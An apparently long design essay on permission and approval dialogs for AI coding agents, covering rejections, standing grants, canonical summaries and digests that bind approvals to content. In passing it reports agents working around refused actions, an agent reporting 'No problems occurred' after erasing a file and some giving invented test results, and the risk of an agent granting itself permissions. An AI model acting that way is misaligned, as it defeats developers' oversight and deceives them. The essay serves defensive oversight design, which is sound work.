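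The experiment had no group that worked by exception, so its results don't show that exception works better than asking for consent. A pilot who looks at a bad plan and misses the problem ends up with the same outcome under either arrangement, but the outcomes differ when nobody looks at the plan. During the developer's hour away, the rows stay in place under consent and are deleted under exception. The effect of time pressure on the pilots is also a reason to avoid countdowns when the approver is present, although that pressure came from flying the aircraft, not from a countdown.

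### When waiting is dangerous

Some systems can't wait for an answer. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. When a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up without waiting for the pilot's approval. The pilot might not respond in time, either because they are concentrating on a target or because a hard turn has drained blood from their brain and left them unconscious.

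The air force authorized the manoeuvre in advance by installing the system, and pilots fly knowing what it will do. The pilot's silence doesn't authorize the manoeuvre here either, and only helps to show that the pilot is not going to act in time. In the terms used for agents, the air force's authorization is a standing grant with very narrow conditions.

Similar conditions could justify letting an agent act while a request is unanswered:

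- Waiting would cause serious harm before the person could reasonably respond.
- The action does much less harm than waiting, even if the system has misjudged the situation.
- The system can recognize the situation reliably, and people have tested that it does.
- Somebody with the authority to do so agreed to this specific response beforehand.
- The system waits as long as it safely can, and the person can interrupt it at any time.

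The designers of the collision-avoidance system took the second and last conditions seriously. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

An agent can meet these conditions too. Suppose that at 11:30 p.m. it discovers a faulty clean-up job that will delete customer records at midnight, and the developer doesn't answer. If the developer has agreed in advance that the agent may pause scheduled deletions, it should pause this one at 11:55. Pausing by mistake would only delay the clean-up until morning, while waiting could lose the records. The agent should not cancel the job permanently, because a pause is enough to deal with the emergency.

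A similar request does not meet the conditions. A server's disk will be full in 20 minutes, which will take down the company's website, and the agent asks to delete old log files to make room. The agent has to wait for an answer, because the company can recover from the outage, though it is costly, but nobody can recover the logs if there is no other copy. The logs may also be the only record of what filled the disk. If the developer has allowed it in advance, the agent could move them to another disk in the meantime.

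## What happens after a rejection

Suppose the developer notices a customer's name in the test-accounts request and presses "Reject", so the 1,204 rows stay in the database. A minute later, the agent asks to delete the same rows with a different command. The developer can reject this request just as easily, but the first refusal has achieved very little.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study, includes a similar account from a software practitioner. The participant was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the participant believed it had worked around the refusals. Codex may simply have found a permitted way to do the task, as Salerno and colleagues point out, but the participant had no way to tell.

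### From the button to the model

The host application withholds the rejected call, so that call cannot affect the rows, whatever the model does. The message the application returns to the model only influences what the model proposes next. The agent may stop, ask what the developer wants, or try something else.

Products differ in how a user who rejects an action chooses whether the agent continues. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, if a Claude Code user adds a comment to a "No", the model receives the comment as the reason and the agent continues. A "No" without a comment ends the turn, at least when the prompt comes from the main conversation. An unofficial March 2026 copy of the Codex documentation on Mintlify lists a separate answer for each result. "Decline" sends the agent an error and lets it try an alternative, while "Cancel turn" stops everything. Separate labels are clearer,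 because a Claude Code user has to know that leaving the comment empty stops the work.

If the agent continues, the message determines how much it has to guess.

| Message to the model | What the agent still has to guess |
|---|---|
| "Denied." | Who refused, why, and whether any rows are gone |
| "The user rejected this action. It was not performed." | Why the user refused |
| "The user rejected this action. It was not performed. Reason: four of these rows are real customers." | Which four, and whether the user would approve deleting the rest |

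An agent that is told only "denied" can't tell whether the refusal came from the developer, a saved rule, a safety check or a session with nobody present. The source matters because the agent can ask a person what they object to, but asking again will not change a rule. Joshi argues that a bare denial encourages the agent to retry or look for workarounds, and recommends that the message name the source and state that the action was not performed. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, the message should also forbid workarounds.

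Without the words "not performed", the agent may also think the rows are gone and start removing the references to them in the 37 files. The people watching need accurate information too. In *ACP*, a bug report about Cursor's command-line agent, a user found that the program marked a tool call "completed" after rejecting it internally.

Joshi tested whether every refusal message in Crewroom identifies its source and states that the action did not run. These tests passed, but they did not measure whether models behave better after reading such a message. Joshi leaves open whether models retry a refused action in another form, and acknowledges that the message cannot prevent this.

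In another of Joshi's experiments, a small model wrote its closing message twice in 3 of 10 runs. After Joshi added an instruction not to repeat it, the duplicate appeared in 5 of 10 runs. A rule in the display software reduced this to 0 of 10. The samples are tiny, and repeating a message is not the same as retrying a deletion, but the result favours enforcing a refusal in software wherever possible.

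### What a no covers

The developer's rejection could have at least three scopes.

| Scope | What the developer has refused | What the agent may still propose |
|---|---|---|
| This exact command | The database command as written | Any other command that deletes the same rows |
| This effect | Deleting this set of rows by any means | A corrected selection, or the file edits alone |
| This goal | Cleaning up the test accounts at all | Other work |

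The host application can enforce the narrowest scope by comparing text, but this gives the developer little protection because the same deletion can usually be written in several ways. Treating every rejection as a refusal of the goal is too broad, because the developer asked for the test accounts to be deleted and presumably still wants that.

Refusing the effect is the best default, although the host application cannot always tell whether two effects are the same. Suppose the agent's next request drops one genuine test account, leaving 1,203 rows that still include all four customers. A request for 1,200 rows that leaves out the four customers would be a proper correction. Both requests overlap almost completely with the original, so a rule based on the amount of overlap would treat them alike. The host application can state the overlap ("You refused to delete 1,200 of these rows at 2:10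 p.m.") and let the developer decide.

This works only if the new request reaches the developer. A standing grant might cover the replacement command, which would then delete the rows without another dialog. After a rejection, the host application should therefore ask the developer before any further change to those rows, even if an existing grant would normally allow it.

Saved rules are a weak way to enforce the wider scopes. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command covers the command as Claude usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program. For the test accounts, the host application could instead withdraw the agent's permission to write to the customer table until the developer restores it. This would stop any command from changing the table, including commands nobody anticipated. It would also block harmless updates, so it should last only for the current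 task unless the developer extends it.

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In their example, a user could forbid an agent to read a file of passwords, or forbid anything that requires the password. They also note that users often want an agent to look for another way, such as one that needs no sensitive information. A dialog can offer this choice without making rejection harder if "Reject" takes effect at once and the wider options appear afterwards, such as "Also block deletions from this table during this task". If the developer ignores these options, the original action is still rejected.

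### When the agent asks again

A second request is fair if something relevant has changed and the request identifies the change. For example, the agent may have removed the four customers, found a backup, or split the file edits from the deletion. If it has only reworded its explanation or rewritten the command, it is asking the developer to make the same decision again.

The risk of a mistaken approval grows with every repeat. If p is the chance that an approver wrongly approves a request, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one approval in n requests is

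> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests even with the most informative interface. At that rate, an agent would get at least one approval 56% of the time if it asked three times, and 75% of the time if it asked five times. The real figures are probably lower because someone who has refused once may have spotted the problem and will remember it, although fatigue makes approval more likely.

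The European Commission's proposal on single-click refusal of cookies also includes a waiting period before a website may ask again. A fixed waiting period would work badly for agents because it would delay a corrected request as much as an unchanged one. Limiting repeated requests for the same effect makes more sense.

Joshi describes a breaker that ends the turn after several refusals. This stops loops, but it can also end the turn before the agent proposes a good alternative. Crewroom has such a breaker, but Joshi chose its limit without evidence and leaves open what the limit should be. What the breaker counts probably matters more than the limit. A developer who refuses five unrelated edits in an afternoon is reviewing the work normally, whereas two refusals of the same deletion suggest that the agent has misunderstood. The agent could then stop proposing commands and ask in plain text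 what the developer wants.

Claude Code stops after a single "No" without a comment. This is reasonable, because an agent with no explanation has little to base a correction on. But it also discourages refusal, because rejecting one small edit may halt an hour of other work. Some people will approve the edit to keep the job going. Offering "Reject and continue" beside "Reject and stop" would let them refuse the edit without stopping the other work.

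### "Always allow" and the missing "always deny"

The Agent Client Protocol defines four kinds of answer to a permission request: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. Its example request offers only allow once and reject once. A Cursor user complained in the feature request *ACP* that Cursor's command-line agent offered every kind except reject always.

In the source code of *vtcode-acp 0.121.0*, the prompt for VT Code, another coding agent, has all four. *Granular Tool Permission Buttons (#46284)*, a January 2026 change to the code editor Zed, added "always allow" buttons with two levels of scope and described lasting denials as a setting.

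| Agent | Lasting approval offered in the prompt | Lasting denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" | A rule the user adds in the permissions menu or a settings file |
| Codex, in the unofficial copy | "Accept for session" or "Accept and add to policy" | Not among the listed answers |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Allow always | Not offered in the prompt, according to the user |
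| Zed, January 2026 | "Always allow" for a tool or a pattern | A pattern in the settings |
| VT Code | Allow always | Deny always, in the prompt |

Each prompt in the table could pass a test for symmetric controls, since one yes and one no take the same effort. Over a whole session, however, refusing takes more effort than allowing. If an agent asks 20 times to use a tool the developer doesn't want it to use, the developer has to press no 20 times, while allowing the tool takes one press.

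Designers have reasons to leave "always deny" out of a prompt. A person may forget a lasting denial and later wonder why the agent cannot finish a task. Broad denials can also be hard to override on purpose. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a narrower permission cannot create an exception. A button labeled "Always deny" may also lead people to expect more protection than a text-matching rule can provide.

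None of these is a good reason to omit the option. If the refusal message names the rule, a user who has forgotten it can see what to remove. An accurate label can show which commands the rule matches. If the developer wants to exclude a tool completely, the host application can stop offering it to the model, so the agent cannot request it. Claude Code does this when a deny rule names a whole tool.

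A lasting denial also has to override older approvals. Joshi lists several known ways permission systems fail, including when an old "always allow" overrides a newer denial. Joshi's rule is that software must decide whether to refuse an action before it consults the session's mode, automatic checks or the person. Crewroom does not yet follow this rule. Zed's deny patterns block an action even when the user has told the agent to approve everything else, according to its *tool permissions* documentation.

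### The width, storage and removal of standing grants

A standing grant can cover one exact command, every command with the same beginning, or a whole tool. In Claude Code, for example, "git log *" allows commands that show a project's history, while "git *" allows every command in Git, a version-control program. The software often chooses how much the grant covers. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, the documentation of another command-line agent, explains that "Yes, don't ask again" saves the most stable prefix of the command. The user may think they have approved only the command they just read.

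A less obvious weakness of exact grants is that they can authorize effects nobody has seen, because the same command can act on different data later. If the developer permanently allowed the command that deletes accounts with "test" in the email address, it could delete new customers' accounts next month. For deletions that depend on changing data, the dialog should limit approval to a single run.

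According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers a lasting or session-wide approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. When a user permanently approves several joined commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five. Joshi recommends showing what an approval covers before saving it. On a phone, where people cannot read that description, "always allow" should count as a single approval.

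Where a grant is stored determines how long it lasts and who can change it. Grants in memory disappear when the program restarts. A project file makes them available to colleagues, who may also be able to edit it. Joshi's rule is that the model must not be able to write to the file in any mode, because otherwise it could give itself permission. In tests, all attempts to change the file through Crewroom's file tools and restricted command line failed.

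Claude Code saves permanent shell approvals in a settings file at the root of the project's repository, and they apply to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Approvals for file edits end with the session. The settings folder is protected, but the mode that skips permission prompts also skips them for writes to that folder, so the protection is weaker than Joshi's rule requires. Zed lets users approve access outside the agent's restricted environment for one action, for the rest of a conversation or always. It saves only the permanent approvals in its settings.

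People have to find a grant before they can revoke it. Claude Code's permissions menu lists every rule and the file it came from, and removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call. CodeBuddy offers a similar list. These menus help people who remember to look, but a developer can create a grant with one press and then see no sign of it for months. The host application could also show a short notice whenever a grant lets an action run, with a link to remove the grant.

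Software should not create a standing grant just because someone usually says yes. Salerno and colleagues found that repeated approval can come from fatigue or deadlines as well as trust, so approving 30 requests in a morning does not mean a developer has agreed to have the next one approved automatically.

### Why reasons should be optional

A reason helps the agent correct its request, but requiring one makes rejection harder. With the illustrative weights from Awakan and colleagues, a reject button plus a required text field scores 2.5, compared with 1.0 for approval. People in a hurry will type "x" or "wrong", and an agent that takes those words as guidance may do worse than one given no reason.

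An organisation that needs reasons for its records can ask for them after the rejection has taken effect. Short preset reasons, such as "Wrong rows" and "Explain first", would reduce typing, but people should still be able to reject without giving a reason. No study appears to have compared required, optional and preset reasons in an agent's approval dialog.

The host application must not treat a comment on a rejection as permission. An agent might read "Four of these are real customers" as approval to delete the other 1,200 rows, but the developer has not seen the corrected list, so the comment should lead to a new request. A comment on an approval can arrive too late. In Claude Code, the action runs before the model receives a comment attached to "Yes", so developers who want to change a request have to reject it. If they approved the deletion and added "but keep the four customers", those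 four rows would be deleted too.

The text field can also cause mistakes. Anthropic documents that until version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. Someone explaining an objection to an edit could therefore have approved it with one keystroke.

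## Destructive details and summaries the approver can check

The developer can object to deleting four customers' accounts only if the dialog shows that the request includes them. The developer would need luck to notice a name such as Testa among 1,204 rows, so the dialog has to put the dangerous part of the request where the developer will see it.

### Five facts that should need no click

An approver should be able to read five facts without scrolling, opening a menu or expanding a panel.

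| Fact | What the test-accounts dialog would show |
|---|---|
| The action | Delete rows permanently; edit files |
| Its target | The "customers" table in the production database; files in the website project |
| The amount affected | 1,204 rows and 37 files |
| The recipient | None, because nothing leaves the company |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Rows: no backup found. Files: yes, from saved versions |

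Many approvers will not read a request in full. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they skim requests. Some look at only one part, with 31.8% checking the file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title.

Deleting a file is more serious when no other copy exists, and an approver can't tell whether one does from the word "delete". Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and by what means. "Backup from 02:00 today" is worth the few extra words over "Can be undone", because the developer can see that a restore would lose the morning's changes.

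*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar dialog, with a plain-language summary, a colour that shows how reversible the action is, and an expandable panel for the agent's reasons. The proposal doesn't include how much the action would affect, although "delete the test accounts" could mean 12 rows or 1,204.

All five facts can be correct and the developer can still miss the mistake, because a request to delete 1,204 genuine test accounts would produce the same table. A dialog can't show every row, so it should show the ones that would change the developer's answer. Here those are the four customers' rows, which belong on the card itself. The 1,200 test accounts can stay in a collapsed list, since they add nothing to the summary.

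### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

The text of a command may contain few of these facts. In the test-accounts request, the command contains a condition, roughly "email contains 'test'", but not the number 1,204, which the host application has to work out.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what happens when prompts leave this work to the user. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run everything without asking. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

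Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all of them, and then reviewed its labels.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to files (some reports fall in both groups). For example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt displayed a generated script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. A single line could have explained that the script would change "hello" to "replaced" in that file. The same prompt included an option to skip future approvals for the command that edits files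 in place.

Short commands can be just as opaque. A prompt that names a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

The 31 reports are about 11% of the collection, but that share doesn't measure how often such prompts cause harm, because people post about failures and not about uneventful approvals. We also can't tell from a report whether a clearer prompt would have led that user to refuse. The study does establish that the fault occurs in real use. Its classification of causes fits the remedy its researchers built, so another team might have chosen different categories.

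One remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. After the agent runs its command, the user sees which files it added, modified, deleted or renamed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect the changes noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold and a user could still reject them.

This method doesn't work for a customer database on another server. For that, the host application can run the deletion's condition as a read-only search and count the matching rows. The data may change between the count and the deletion, so the approval must also cover only the rows that were counted.

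### Two summaries of the same request

The agent might describe its request like this:

> Clean up 1,204 leftover test accounts and tidy the files that mention them.

The canonical summary, which the host application builds by fixed rules, could read:

> - Delete 1,204 rows permanently from "customers" (production database)
> - Selected by: email contains "test"
> - 4 of these accounts have orders
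> - Edit 37 files in the website project
> - Sends nothing outside the company
> - Undo: rows no (no backup found); files yes (saved versions)

The agent's version gets the number and general purpose right. It omits the database, the selection rule, the lack of a backup and the four accounts with orders, and "clean up" makes a permanent deletion sound routine. Its worst fault is calling all 1,204 accounts "test accounts", because that is the claim the developer needs to check. The agent searched for "test", assumed every match was a test account, and wrote its summary on that assumption. A longer or more careful summary by the same agent would probably repeat the mistake. The canonical version states the rule that selected the accounts instead of saying what they are, and a developer who reads "email contains 'test'" may realize that some surnames also contain those letters.

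The line about orders takes extra work because orders don't appear in the command. Someone has to give the host application a rule such as "count the records in other tables that refer to the rows this command would delete". Fixed rules therefore suit tools whose inputs have well-defined meanings, such as those for deleting rows or sending an email. For an arbitrary script, little beyond its name can be derived from such rules, so an accurate canonical summary would include the line "Effects on files unknown".

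Agents' accounts of their own work are also unreliable after the fact. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that show how the agent reacted to harm, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. These figures come only from cases that went wrong, so they can't be applied to ordinary work, but they suggest that an agent's description is a poor safeguard when the approver most needs one.

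### The host application's warning comes before the agent's reason

A canonical summary can't show why the agent is trying to delete the rows, so the card still includes the agent's own explanation. Joshi puts it second, below a separate labelled row with the host application's reason for stopping the action, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command.

In the test-accounts dialog, the first row would be "4 of these accounts have orders", and a later row would be "Agent's reason: these accounts are left over from last year's testing". A developer who reads the reason first may assume the orders are test orders. Showing the orders first lets the developer consider whether the reason explains them. Labelling the reason as the agent's also prevents the developer from mistaking it for something the host application has verified.

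The design adds one row. Joshi tested whether Crewroom displays the warning first, but not whether people then make better decisions. In what seems to be the only direct comparison, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that 15 language models acting as approvers refused 98% of unsafe requests when they saw a card written by the host application and 30% when they saw only the agent's description. Because the approvers were models, this is weak evidence about people.

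The warning has to be specific to the request. "This action may be dangerous" is true of every deletion, so people would soon click past it.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence on what people do with more informative dialogs. In their invoice case, an ordinary-looking email could send an auditor data that the user had forbidden the agent to share. They designed an interface for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and compared it with three others.

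The plainest interface showed a short description of the action. The next added the exact inputs of the tool call. A third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The ledger arranged the same facts as the third interface around the result. It showed the user's restriction, quoted, at the top, the file's history beside the pending action, and a statement of the combined consequence directly above the buttons. For the invoices, the statement showed that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The statement did not label this a violation, so the approver still had to compare it with the restriction.

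The 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. After two practice requests, each person answered 12 more, 6 unsafe and 6 harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some took the agent 12 steps.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
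|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact inputs added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher number means that people found the task more demanding.

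Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last. Nearly three quarters of that drop (22.5 points) came with the added information, and the remaining 8.3 points came with the ledger, which organized it. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, they estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log (95% credible interval: a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). That range includes no effect, so organizing the information may have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

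The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly firmer. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with it than with the log, with an interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds that just excludes zero. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), though this difference could be due to chance. The effect on harmless requests is just as uncertain, with an adjusted fall of 1.7 points and an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5.

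The third interface added the user's instructions and the log together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. This matters for design because instructions often fit on one line, while a log may fill several screens. If most of the benefit came from the instructions, a dialog could get it by quoting "remove the test accounts" above the canonical summary. A fifth group that saw the instructions without the log would show how much the instructions helped on their own.

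For someone who answers 20 requests a day, replacing the short description with the ledger would add roughly six minutes of reading. The extra time is justified if one of the requests could delete customers' accounts, but it is a lot to ask for 20 trivial edits.

The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses the chain too much, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

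The unpaid volunteers came from social media and knew that their only job was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Professional approvers who rarely see an unsafe request may read less. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

### When a clear summary is wrong

The ledger's consequence statement is easy to believe, so if it is wrong, it may persuade an approver who would have found the problem in the log. Similarly, if the test-accounts card's rule for finding orders searched an old, empty table, the card would show "0 of these accounts have orders", and a developer who had doubts about the selection might dismiss those doubts.

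Research on how people review agents' work makes this risk plausible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked what agents had done. Participants missed errors when they read the usual list of steps. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a display redesigned to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

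Hossain and colleagues raise the objection against their own design. They answer that every claim in a summary must link to the recorded events that support it, and that missing evidence must appear as missing. Their monitor, the software that tracks where each file came from, can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation". Similarly, the test-accounts card would show "Orders not checked" instead of a reassuring zero, and would link "4 of these accounts have orders" to the four rows.

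A separate test of the monitor, without participants, indicates roughly how often the summary would be wrong. Of 120 unsafe requests, the monitor detected 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. An approver who refused every request it flagged or marked "unknown" would have approved 5.8% of the unsafe requests, compared with the 24.2% that people approved when they used the ledger and judged for themselves. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ, but it suggests that relying on a good monitor is not always worse than judging for oneself. Relying on the monitor is riskier when its records are incomplete. With some records missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had them all.

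Links let approvers check a claim, but an approver in a hurry may instead treat the presence of a link as proof that the claim is sound. The study did not measure how often participants opened the linked events. All the consequence statements were meant to be correct, so the study also could not show what happens when one is wrong.

Hossain and colleagues point out that no experiment has yet given approvers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measured how many they catch. Such an experiment would be most useful if one group saw the same false statement without links and another saw only the log. If people with links caught no more errors than people without them, links would have failed as a safeguard against wrong summaries, and showing a wrong summary could be worse than showing none.

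### When everything is on screen

A designer who distrusts summaries could show all 1,204 rows and all 37 edits. At 25 rows to a screen, the developer would have to read all 49 screens of rows to be sure of finding the four customers.

People read less carefully as a list goes on. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 developers to review a code change that covered five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, then swapped the two files for half of the participants. The odds of finding one defect, a discount rule that skipped some customers who qualified, were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference to the other defect, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong calculation. Some mistakes may stand out wherever they are, but a customer's email address among a thousand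 similar ones probably won't.

A file's position matters less in real projects than it did in that experiment. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 code changes from 182 GitHub projects. Of the files that reviewers saw first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those they saw thirtieth. The length of a change had a clearer effect on attention. Each extra file cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If that held across the whole range, the odds for a file in a 37-file change would be about 4% of those in a two-file change. These figures overstate the loss of attention, because a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting and large changes often contain trivial files.

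These findings seem to conflict with the ledger study, where the interface with a full log did much better than the one with a short description. But those logs covered at most 12 steps, which a willing reader can finish in well under a minute. Nobody has tested the same comparison with a thousand rows. People also give up sooner outside experiments. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The researchers conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find instead of simply showing more.

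### A rule for collapsing detail

A dialog may collapse a detail if anything in it that could change the approver's answer would also change the visible text. To test this, a designer can imagine the worst plausible item in the collapsed part and check whether the visible text would be different.

Suppose the card shows only "Delete 1,204 rows" and hides the list. The card fails because its visible text would stay the same if a customer's account replaced a test account in the list. Adding the line "4 of these accounts have orders" makes the card pass for customers who have placed orders, because the 4 would become a 5 and the developer could notice. The card still fails for a customer who signed up yesterday and has bought nothing, so the host application might also count accounts with a recent login.

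In practice, the rule comes to four requirements:

- The five facts stay outside anything collapsed.
- Fixed rules check every hidden item, and the card lists the exceptions.
- The label on the collapsed part gives the exact number of items and names the check, as in "1,200 more accounts, none with orders".
- One press opens the collapsed part, and that press can't approve the request.

| Part of the request | May the dialog collapse it? | Why |
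|---|---|---|
| The 1,200 accounts without orders | Yes, under a label that names the check | They repeat the summary |
| The four accounts with orders | No | They would change the answer |
| The full database command | Yes, if the table and the selection rule stay in view | The summary already states its effect |
| The 37 file names | Only after a check for sensitive files | One of them might control who can log in |
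| "No backup found" | No | It determines how much a mistake costs |
| The agent's reason | Yes | The host application has not verified it |

No set of checks can anticipate every item that might matter, so the rule reduces the risk without removing it. Actions that no one can undo warrant more checks. For the 37 file edits, which the developer can reverse, a check for sensitive files may be enough.

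A small screen can hide text that the designer meant to show. If a phone shows only the first 80 characters of a command and the name of the production database comes after them, the developer doesn't see the target. Designers should run the same test on the smallest screen the product supports. Joshi adds that a command can contain invisible characters or characters that reverse the direction of the text. Joshi recommends displaying these characters as codes and scrolling a long command to its end.

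The rule also fails when there are too many exceptions. If 300 of the 1,204 accounts had orders, a list of them would be almost as hard to read as the full table. The important fact would be the number, because a selection rule that includes 300 customers is wrong. The host application could then withhold the approve button and send the request back to the agent for a narrower selection.

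## Digests and searchable diff views

The developer may read an accurate card, press "Approve" and still lose data they meant to keep, because the request can change before the deletion runs. The agent might revise the command while the dialog is open, or a fault in the host application might attach the approval to a newer version of the request. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action a person approves differs from the one that runs. A digest lets the host application detect this mismatch.

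### How a digest ties an approval to its content

1. The host application gathers everything that determines what the action will do, such as the tool, the database, the selection rule and the new content of each file.
2. It writes all of this in one fixed form, so that the same action always produces the same text.
3. It puts the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text changes nearly all of them.
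4. It shows the dialog. If the developer presses "Approve", the answer carries the digest of the version on screen, and the host application stores it.
5. Just before running the action, it computes the digest again from what it is about to run.
6. If the digests match, the action runs once. If they differ, the host application cancels the approval and asks again.

Sending the digest with the answer matters when the agent revises the request just as the developer presses the button. An answer that meant only "approve the current request" would then authorize a revision the developer had never seen.

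In this schematic example, the selection rule loses one letter after the approval. The digests are made up and shortened.

| | Selection rule | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer approved | email contains "test" | 4e91 … c07a |
| What is about to run | email contains "tes" | b83d … 15f2 |

The new rule would also delete any customer with "tessa" in their address. The second dialog should show the two rules side by side, because the digests show only that something changed.

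The fixed form is necessary because even differences that don't change what a request does will change its digest. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Two programs can write the same request with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and so produce different digests. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) gives rules that leave only one way to write the request. Programs that follow them remove the spaces between elements, sort the fields by name, write numbers in a standard way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encode the text as UTF-8. The document is informational, not an internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

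The rules also forbid repeating a field. If the table field appeared twice in a request, first as "test_users" and then as "customers", the dialog might show one table while the database acted on the other.

The scheme uses a common number format that cannot represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion. A program that ignores this limit could round customer account 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, so deleting either account would produce the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. The scheme also keeps lists in their original order, which can matter for a list of commands but not for a set of rows to delete. The host application should therefore sort the row numbers itself, or a reordered list will cancel a valid approval.

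### What the digest has to cover

A digest detects changes only in the content it covers. The same selection rule can select different rows later, so the host application should include the list of 1,204 rows in the digest and delete only those rows. Somebody can also change a script without changing its name, so the digest of a request to run a script has to cover the script's contents.

The digest should also cover the facts the developer relied on. If one of the 1,200 accounts without orders places an order after the approval, the list of rows stays the same but the summary is out of date. The host application can recheck the orders and delete the rows in a single database transaction, which can prevent other changes in between.

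A digest that covers too much causes false alarms. If it includes the time of the request or the agent's explanation, a new timestamp or a reworded sentence will cancel the approval of an unchanged deletion. People who have to approve the same thing twice for no visible reason may stop reading the second request.

A matching digest shows that the action is the one the developer approved, but not that approving it was sensible. If the developer overlooked the customer named Testa, the host application will confirm the match and delete that account with the rest. Hossain and colleagues bind each approval to the inputs the person reviewed, but their tests measured how well the software blocked suspicious actions, not how often requests change after approval.

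### How well people compare fingerprints

Software can compare all 64 characters of a digest every time, but people are less reliable. The evidence comes from encryption key fingerprints, which are computed much like digests. Messaging apps can display these fingerprints so that two people can check that nobody has substituted a different key.

Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, showed 1,047 people a business card beside a phone and asked whether the key fingerprints on them matched. Four of the 40 scored comparisons simulated an attacker who generates enormous numbers of keys and keeps one whose fingerprint looks almost right. In those four, the fingerprints differed only in the middle.

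| Format of the code | Attacks missed | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters A to F) | 50 of 479 (10.4%) | 11.2 s |
| Unrelated words, PGP list | 39 of 444 (8.8%) | 13.0 s |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 38 of 447 (8.5%) | 10.2 s |
| Digits only | 59 of 931 (6.3%) | 10.6 s |
| Unrelated words, Peerio list | 28 of 487 (5.7%) | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 28 of 936 (3.0%) | 12.3 s |

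Hexadecimal, the usual way to print a SHA-256 digest, did worst. Nonsense sentences such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer" did best, although people wrongly rejected slightly more matching codes in that format. The advantage over hexadecimal is statistically clear for sentences and borderline for plain digits.

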